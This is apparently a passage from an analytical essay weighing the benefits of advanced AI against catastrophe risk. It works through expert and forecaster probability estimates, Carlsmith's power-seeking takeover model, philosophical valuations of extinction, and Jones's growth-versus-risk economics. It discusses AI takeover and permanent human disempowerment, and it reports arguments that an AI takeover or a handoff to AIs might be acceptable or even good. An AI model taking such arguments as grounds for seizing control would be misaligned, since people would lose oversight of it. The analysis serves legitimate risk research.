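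Other recent estimates are much higher because they cover milder outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, those who rated misalignment gave it a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, counted as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

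The most careful exercise on extinction alone is still the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among 32 AI experts and 0.38% among 89 superforecasters. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes, including about three percentage points from AI.

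Prominent individuals tend to give higher numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, over 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that such figures often refer to different outcomes or have no deadline. For example, it lists 46% for Christiano, but that is one of three estimates in his 2023 post that could each be called his "p(doom)". He gave 46% as the probability that humanity will somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 20% for most people dying within those ten years.

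In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). This is at least twice the probability that the institute's median expert gives to a much milder catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

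Polls of the public mostly measure worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives.

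IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security professionals that came closer to the break-even question. Like Aaronson, the respondents compared the risk they believed in with the risk they would tolerate, and 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

### Does a good track record show who is right?

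The gap between AI experts and superforecasters matters more because neither group has proved more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. It is also unclear how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eighty. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to test, once the questions about 2030 are settled, whether short-term accuracy goes with accuracy over five to eight years.

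Debate has not closed the gap either. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that neither group had moved much after weeks of discussion. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was then 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions for settling the dispute was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

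The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Some of their disagreement is therefore about timing, though the longer question also covers milder outcomes. The break-even formula has no deadline, so if the benefit it counts extends beyond 2100, *p* must cover the same period, and forecasts that stop at 2100 are too low.

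### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate *p* is to break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect the world. He estimated the probability of six developments by 2070, assuming for each that the earlier ones had happened.

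The table gives his estimates, followed by the results of moving each of the first five down or up by ten percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
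| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Few people could defend the difference between 40% and 50% for any of these steps, yet the highest product is more than six times the lowest. The errors are also less likely to cancel out than if they were independent, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become, for example, is likely to be too low on several steps at once. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

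The first two steps concern whether people will build such systems at all, so they don't belong in the break-even formula. Leaving them out raises Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 9.9%, with a range from 4.7% to 17.8%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the break-even probability is 10%, and his figures put the expected payoff almost exactly at zero. Changing each step's probability by ten percentage points would make the payoff clearly positive or negative.

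Someone who finds several of the steps to catastrophe implausible will estimate a very low probability of it. To illustrate the view that people just won't build unfriendly AI, Growiec and Prettner assign a 50% chance to the arrival of transformative AI and 1% to each of the three later steps in their scheme, which puts the probability of doom at about 0.01%. They link this view to the AI researcher Yann LeCun but stress that the numbers are theirs, not his.

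Long chains can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each left him with about 2%, but he won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed. A candidate who had cleared the first three hurdles would be much stronger than he had seemed in August, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In Carlsmith's case, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people in that world would be bad at controlling them. The probability of the fifth step has to be estimated for that world.

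On the other hand, that much damage might frighten governments into acting. Some of the institute's panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Carlsmith's figure, the product of his six estimates, also covers only one kind of catastrophe. It excludes, for example, a terrorist using AI to design a virus, so if his estimates are right, the total risk from AI is higher than his figure.

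### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from known physics, and a forecaster can use judgement when neither method is available. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no theory precise enough to calculate the risk, which leaves judgement. Forecasters can show good judgement on questions that come up often, but they can't build a track record of predicting extinctions.

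Others make similar objections. Mandel calls AI extinction an extreme case of the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which past events are similar enough to learn from. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that the public treats figures like Hubinger's as expert estimates, although no field has a record of predicting such events. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes giving such estimates as making up a number to avoid thinking about a complicated subject.

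The inconsistent survey answers and the sensitivity of Carlsmith's product both support these critics. The estimates are too unreliable for the difference between 5% and 10% to count as a finding. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable citizens can reject. They prefer measures that would be worth taking whether the risk is large or small.

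Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts the theory behind the higher estimates. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2026 essay in which Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate "how difficult it is to predict AI behavior from first principles". Amodei says that the way AI systems generalise from their training has repeatedly proved mysterious, so a tidy story about instrumental convergence may easily be wrong. His objection applies mainly to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps, which Thorstad also doubts.

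Häggström replies that if laboratory experience has given Amodei reasons to expect a better outcome, he should explain them. That seems fair. If nobody can predict how a new AI will behave, confident predictions of safety are as unjustified as confident predictions of disaster such as MIRI's. Amodei doesn't seem to draw a reassuring conclusion himself, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of doom as 10–25%.

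Someone who refuses to estimate *p* still has to decide whether to build advanced AI. If the loss is nine times the benefit, someone who goes by expected value is acting as if *p* were below 10% if they build it and above 10% if they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, are worth taking whatever *p* is. That is true of cheap precautions, but the decision whether to build a superintelligence does depend on *p*.

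Ignorance doesn't make a risk either small or large. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high, rather than because he shared its founder's level of concern. Someone who knows nothing might still assign 50% to doom because there are two possibilities, doom and no doom. If they then split doom into extinction and disempowerment, the same method would raise its probability to two-thirds, although nothing about the world had changed.

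Financial markets might seem to offer a way around the surveys, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people save less if they expect either to be much richer soon or to be dead. Lenders then demand higher interest rates in both cases. In a standard model, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*,

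where *ρ* measures impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *γ* says how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If *γ* is 2, one extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by two points, and so does a 2% yearly risk of extinction. A low rate would suggest that investors expect neither boom nor doom soon, but a high rate would not show which of them they expected.

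### When *p* is a range

Someone who cannot defend a single value of *p* may still be willing to defend a range. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, and all you know is that between 1 and 30 of them are red. You might say that the probability of drawing a red ball lies between 1% and 30%, and refuse to say any value in that range is more likely than another. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. Unlike a single estimate of, say, 15%, it doesn't always determine which bets you should take.

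For AI, a range of 1–30% would include the median and mean answers of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, but not the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters or Yudkowsky. The range doesn't determine the sign of the payoff when the break-even probability, *B*/(*B* + *L*), lies inside it. The break-even probability is 30% when the loss *L* is 7/3 times the benefit *B*, and 1% when the loss is 99 times the benefit. The table shows the payoff at each end of the range, in multiples of *B*.

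| Size of loss | *p* = 1% | *p* = 30% | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 2*B* | 0.97 | 0.10 | Always positive |
| *L* = 9*B* | 0.90 | −2.0 | Undetermined |
| *L* = 50*B* | 0.49 | −14.3 | Undetermined |
| *L* = 200*B* | −1.01 | −59.3 | Always negative |

A person who thinks the loss is only twice the benefit doesn't need a better estimate of *p*, and neither does one who thinks it is 200 times the benefit. People whose estimates of the loss fall between these need either a narrower range for *p* or a rule for deciding without one.

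One cautious rule is to judge each choice by the worst probability in the range, here 30%. Building advanced AI is then acceptable only if the loss is less than 7/3 of the benefit. Only the upper end of the range matters under this rule, so evidence that *p* might be as low as 0.1% would not change the decision. That upper end may be the least well-founded number in the argument, yet raising it from 30% to 60% would reduce the largest acceptable loss from 7/3 to 2/3 of the benefit.

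A more permissive rule rejects a choice only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. If the loss is nine times the benefit, this rule permits both building and not building. The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that people who reason this way can turn down free money. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the urn in succession. In the first, you lose $10 if the ball is red and win $2 if it isn't. In the second, you win $11 if the same ball is red and lose $1 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees you $1. But the first bet is favourable only if the probability of red is below 1/6, and the second only if it is above 1/12. Your range includes probabilities above and below both numbers, so the rule lets you decline both bets.

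Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that you should consider the two bets together, in which case declining both would violate the rule. Choices about AI also come in sequences, because a decision to fund safety research or delay a release affects what people will know and can still do when they make the next decision. Judging a whole plan is therefore safer than judging each step alone for anyone with a wide range of probabilities.

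## What value should the catastrophic outcome be given?

The break-even probability depends on the size of the loss, and people disagree about that at least as much as about *p*. If an AI killed everyone, the loss might be a few decades of life for each person alive today. It might also include the lives of everyone who would have lived over the next billion years, and some people would subtract from the loss any good the AI later did with the resources.

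### Counting the people alive today

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts people's lives short, and the absence of later generations is no loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this a large disaster, but one of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. At the same average, today's eight billion people would lose about 320 billion years of life.

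Ordinary benefits can be large enough to weigh against a loss of 40 years per person. If AI gave everyone something worth ten extra years of life, the break-even probability would be 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If it gave them something worth two years, the break-even probability would be about 5%.

Bostrom also thought that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. Even a 1% chance of that could have enormous expected value for them, if much longer lives and greater mental powers kept adding value. If people would have had no such chance without advanced AI, it belongs in *B*. The formula already multiplies *B* by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so also adding the lost chance to *L* would count it twice.

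### Counting everyone who might live

An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who might never come to exist. Bostrom estimated how many there could be in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, by assuming that it has 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Simulated people would need far fewer resources. If computers around each star ran 10⁴² operations per second and a mind needed 10¹⁷, a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives.

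These are losses from delay, which is what Bostrom meant by astronomical waste. The reference article *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction. Extinction is far worse than delay because it loses the whole future. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a 1% chance of losing a billion-year future is as bad as starting it ten million years late. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of reducing delay. He assumed that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He thought his conclusion would survive some weakening of the last two assumptions.

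Counting future generations does not always make the loss larger than the benefit. If humanity would settle the galaxies anyway and AI would only let it start a century sooner, the head start is worth a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the break-even probability is about one in ten million. But if people would never leave Earth without AI, *B* accounts for nearly all the value, because the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, 10¹³ times as many as the ten billion on Earth. The break-even probability is then almost 100%. An impersonal view makes small risks unacceptable only if humanity could have most of that future without AI, or with AI built later and more safely.

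### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's comparison also assumes that a humanity that escaped extinction now would probably last for a very long time. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad asks what follows if it would not. He starts from a simple model by Ord in which each century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity enjoys a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is

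*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, a 51% chance of surviving three, and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries.

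To apply this to AI, let *r* be the risk from everything else, and suppose that a successful AI would provide a one-time benefit worth one century, without changing later risks. The loss from catastrophe is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and the break-even probability of catastrophe is exactly *r*, which is 20% in the dangerous world and 0.1% in the safe one. People who think humanity will probably destroy itself soon anyway therefore have less to lose from AI.

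Thorstad himself argues against the belief that high risk makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. In the simple model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises it from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. The gain is half a century's value in both cases. The problem remains for pessimists even if later centuries are better. If the *N*th century is *N*² times as valuable as this one, the future is worth 180*v* at a risk of 20%, but about two billion *v* at 0.1%.

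The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. The table shows the value of the future in centuries, calculated with Thorstad's formula for this case and a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 14 | 4 |
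| 0.1% | 641 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 1,077 | 4 |

The future is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts this will happen. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom could reduce the risk so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology, which may become even more dangerous.

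In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. One reader of a summary by Harris objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. The objection is fair, but accepting it does not simply increase the loss from an AI catastrophe. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century without AI, and a successful AI would immediately reduce it to 0.1%. Never building AI is worth 4 centuries and success is worth 999, so building it breaks even at a 99.6% probability of catastrophe. If people could instead wait a century, survive its 20% risk and then build the AI with no chance of catastrophe, waiting would be worth 800 centuries. The break-even probability for building it now would then fall to about 20%.

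Even a small chance of a safer future also makes the future much more valuable on average. If there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20%, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the average value is about 68 centuries, 17 times the pessimist's figure. Thorstad has accepted in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough fall in risk can, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value of preventing extinction. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, complains that academic critics such as Thorstad pay too little attention to this kind of uncertainty. Thorstad's argument therefore works best against people who are sure that the risk will stay high.

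### Would the AI's future be worth anything?

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that someone who counts all future lives impartially cannot treat an AI takeover like an asteroid that kills everyone. The asteroid would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but after a takeover the AIs might settle them. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible and have no reason to prefer human well-being to anyone else's. If the AIs' lives went well, much of the value that Bostrom feared losing would still exist.

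Let *V* be the value of the human future that the AIs replace, and *s* the value of the AIs' future as a share of *V*. The impersonal loss is then (1 − *s*)*V*. Suppose *V* is 99 times the benefit of AI. If the AIs' future is worthless, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1%. It rises to 2% if *s* is 50%, and to 9% if *s* is 90%. On a person-affecting view, *s* makes no difference, because that view counts only beings who would exist anyway, and these AIs would not. Barnett agrees that aligning AI clearly matters for people alive today.

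Barnett gives several reasons to think that *s* might be high. An AI's goals could look pointless to us and still give it satisfaction, much as a luxury watch satisfies a person who wants one. Consciousness may not be rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm. Most theories of consciousness also describe it in terms of information processing that machines could share. AIs that learn from human writing would absorb human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett also doubts that people would use the galaxies especially well, because few of them are utilitarians and he expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

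Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, warns against thinking of AIs as our children. He finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, such as an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" in pursuit of something like profit. Such an AI might fill the galaxies with activity that is good for nobody.

The value of the outcome depends heavily on whether the AIs could feel anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes sentientism, the view that a being matters morally only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. On this view, an AI without such experiences would have no welfare to count, however intelligent it was. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), even a conscious system could fail to matter morally, for example if all its experiences were neutral. But Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*,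 point to theories on which having desires or being an agent might be enough to matter morally, even without consciousness. They claim only that we cannot rule out all of these theories, not that any of them is probable.

Even if the AIs were conscious, their future could be much less valuable than ours. People who set out to create good lives might get far more value from the same resources than an economy that created good lives by accident. Suppose they got 100 times as much, and that such people had a tenth of the resources in a human future but none in the AIs' future. The human future would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9 times as much as the AIs' future, so *s* would be about 9%. Barnett replies that AIs might care more about creating happy lives than people do.

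His low opinion of human control has some support. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects a future without clear moral direction if humans stay in charge, and guesses that such a future would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. However, an AI that seized the world would not be a typical AI. Forethought accepts that the takeover would be evidence that the AI's developers had failed to give it the values they wanted, and that an AI is more likely than a person to have alien values and do nothing worthwhile.

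Barnett concludes that considerations point both ways, so aligning AI may be roughly neutral on a total utilitarian view. That conclusion requires the average *s* to be about 1, and uncertainty about *s* is not enough to make it so. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious and, if they were, a 40% chance that their future would be as good as ours. If their future would otherwise be worthless, the average is 0.2, and most of the loss remains. But *s* can be greater than 1, since digital minds might be extremely numerous and happy. A 10% chance of a future ten times as good as ours, with a 90% chance of a worthless one, gives an average of 1. People who disagree about Barnett's conclusion may therefore disagree mainly about how likely these very good AI futures are.

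### Futures worse than extinction

The value of *s* can also be negative. Minds that can enjoy their lives can probably suffer too, and AIs would be easy to copy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* raises the possibility that a single widely used model contains many beings that matter morally, perhaps one for each active conversation. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the fear that mass-producing artificial minds could cause suffering on a scale humans cannot comprehend. Some philosophers would consider a future full of suffering much worse than an empty universe.

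Even a small chance of such a future can greatly increase *L*. Suppose 99% of takeovers lead to a future with no value, so that the loss is *V*, and 1% lead to suffering 100 times as bad as the human future would have been good. The loss in those cases is 101*V*, and the average loss doubles from *V* to 2*V*.

However, people could also cause suffering on this scale. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding criticises the habit of dividing the future into doom, where AI takes control, and non-doom, where people keep it. He thinks it is unclear which would bring the greater risk of terrible suffering. He reports that Brian Tomasik, who also writes about reducing suffering, gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

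If the expected suffering is the same whoever controls the AI, preventing a takeover does nothing to reduce it. It still matters to the decision whether to build AI at all. Call the value of this suffering *h*, and suppose that it would not happen in the baseline. It reduces *B* by *h* and increases *L* by *h*, so the net expected payoff becomes

(1 − *p*)(*B* − *h*) − *p*(*L* + *h*) = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *h*.

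The payoff falls by *h* at every value of *p*. If *h* is larger than *B*, building AI has a negative expected payoff even with no risk of takeover.

### Survival without control

People might also lose control but survive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view that superintelligence will turn out either very well or very badly, depending on whether people align it. Disempowerment doesn't fit easily into either category. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that it is a likely result of the current course of AI development. He thinks AIs might care about people slightly, enough to let them live as well as a small share of resources allows. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no practical reason to mistreat them.

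Nesov still regards this outcome as a great loss, because AIs would keep almost all of the reachable universe. He thinks humanity could have claimed much more of it by waiting, even for 1,000 years. On an impersonal view that gives the AIs' own future no value, being left with only the Solar System would be nearly as bad as extinction. But on a person-affecting view, people who live long, comfortable lives under AI rule might lose very little, or even gain.

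Adding this outcome splits the loss term in two. If *p*ₑ and *p*_d are the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment, and *L*ₑ and *L*_d are the losses, the payoff is

(1 − *p*ₑ − *p*_d)*B* − *p*ₑ*L*ₑ − *p*_d*L*_d.

Suppose the probability of takeover is 10% and the loss from extinction is nine times the benefit. If every takeover causes extinction, the expected payoff is zero. If only a quarter do, as Greenblatt roughly estimates, the expected payoff also depends on the loss from disempowerment, as the table shows. A negative loss means the survivors are better off than in the baseline.

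| What happens to people who survive | Loss from disempowerment | Payoff at a 10% risk of takeover | Break-even risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives and enjoys half the benefit of AI | −0.5*B* | 0.71*B* | 35% |
| Everyone lives as before | 0 | 0.68*B* | 31% |
| A third of people die, the rest live as before | 3*B* | 0.45*B* | 18% |
| Their future is as bad as extinction | 9*B* | 0 | 10% |
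| Their future is twice as bad as extinction | 18*B* | −0.68*B* | 6% |

The same 10% risk of takeover can therefore leave the payoff clearly positive, zero or clearly negative. The third row is closer to Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll than the first two.

A comfortable life without control might also be hard to sustain. One commenter on Nesov's essay calls it a fragile balance, arguing that if AIs valued people slightly less, they would use the resources for something else and people would die out, and if they valued people slightly more, they would share power. Nesov replies that his argument has to assume AIs have some concern for people. If the commenter is right, disempowerment is less likely than Nesov estimates, and both extinction and much better outcomes are more likely.

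People could also lose control gradually and by consent. Growiec (2026), in *On visions of a good future for humanity*, considers whether this might even be good for them. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, once those AIs are aligned, well tested and able to revise their moral views. A forecast based on Growiec and Prettner's broad definition of takeover may include this future. Using such a forecast in the formula requires a low or negative *L*_d for the part of the probability that covers it.

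## How much extinction risk would economic growth justify?

The break-even probability depends on the sizes of both the benefit *B* and the loss. Economists can compare the two by estimating how much utility people get from what they consume. A society that became 55 times as rich would not become 55 times as happy, so the break-even probability depends heavily on how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

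### When to switch the AI off

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to use a powerful but dangerous AI. Using it for *T* years raises each person's consumption from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. The probability that humanity survives is e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity either dies immediately or consumes *c* forever, so expected welfare is proportional to

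e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the utility of a year's consumption and being dead has a utility of zero. The number of people and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of *T*. Even counting future generations changes nothing here, because they share in the growth as well as the loss.

Suppose the planner considers one more year of use. The extra growth adds *gc* to consumption, which is worth *gcu*′(*c*) in utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The extra risk reduces expected utility by *δu*(*c*). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

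*u*(*c*)/(*cu*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets the value at six.

He assumes that the AI would raise growth to 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". At a risk of 1%, the first year of use raises consumption by 10%, while the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so the AI is worth using. At a risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never starts.

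How long the planner continues at 1% depends on the risk-aversion coefficient *γ*. Jones uses the standard utility function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

with *u*(*c*) = *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* is 1. In that case, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When *γ* is 2, utility is *ū* − 1/*c*. Each doubling then adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds the ceiling *ū*.

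If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six, then *ū* is 6 with log utility and 7 when *γ* is 2. Under the stopping rule, we continue until the value of a year of life reaches 10%/1%, or ten. With log utility, this value is 6 + ln *c*, so ln *c* must reach 4, which means consumption must rise 55-fold and takes 40 years. When *γ* is 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57%.

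| *γ* | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a rise in living standards about three times as large as America's 18-fold rise since 1870. The result is very sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 1.6%, the same planner would use the AI for only two and a half years.

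The acceptable risk also depends on consumption, and average American consumption is far above the world average. When *γ* is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 years of their consumption. A planner acting for such people would start using AI even at a yearly extinction risk of 2%, and would continue for more than five years, for a total risk of about 10%. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to take the risk than richer ones.

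### A single gamble

The break-even formula applies to a single gamble, in which people either build advanced AI or don't. Jones's calibration gives values for *B* and *L*. Today's utility is 6, and extinction reduces it to zero, so *L* is 6. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption raises utility only to 7, so *B* is at most 1 and the break-even probability is at most 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. With log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 10, so the gamble breaks even at a 40% probability of extinction.

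| Consumption if AI goes well | Break-even, *γ* = 1 | Break-even, *γ* = 2 | Break-even, *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 55 times today's | 40% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

When *γ* is 2, doubling consumption provides half of all the utility that growth could ever add. Jones later put the idea more simply in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), saying that people need more years to enjoy what they already have, not a fourth flat-screen television. The paper also argues for much more spending on safety.

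With log utility, the 55-fold rise breaks even at a 40% risk of extinction, but the planner who could choose when to stop accepted only 33%. A gamble at break-even has no expected gain, and the planner wants the largest gain possible. After 40 years of use, expected utility is 0.67 × 10, or about 6.7, compared with 6 for never starting. Another year would lower expected utility, so the planner stops. If the planner continued, the gain would shrink until it disappeared after about 95 years, at a total risk of about 61%. When *γ* is 2, the best total risk is 4%, and the gain disappears at about 10%. Someone who accepts every risk below break-even may therefore take far more risk than is worthwhile.

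These figures also assume that consumption stays at today's level without AI. An online extension of Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, instead assumes growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which in one case reduces the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble and compares 2% growth forever without it to either 10% growth or an immediate "singularity" of infinite consumption. When *γ* is 2, the singularity justifies a risk of 7%, half the earlier figure, because people would get much of the way to the ceiling without AI. Growth of 10% justifies a risk of 4.9%.

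That is almost exactly the 5% median estimate AI researchers gave for extinction or severe disempowerment in Grace and colleagues' survey. Someone who accepted both numbers and treated disempowerment as being as bad as extinction would estimate the net expected payoff of advanced AI to be very close to zero.

A higher risk of takeover would be acceptable if many people would survive it. Thompson points out that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If only a quarter of takeovers caused extinction, and in the rest people lived as they would have without AI, the acceptable risk of takeover would rise from 4.9% to 17%.

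### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers the case in which it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that the planner in Jones's second model would accept.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
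|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

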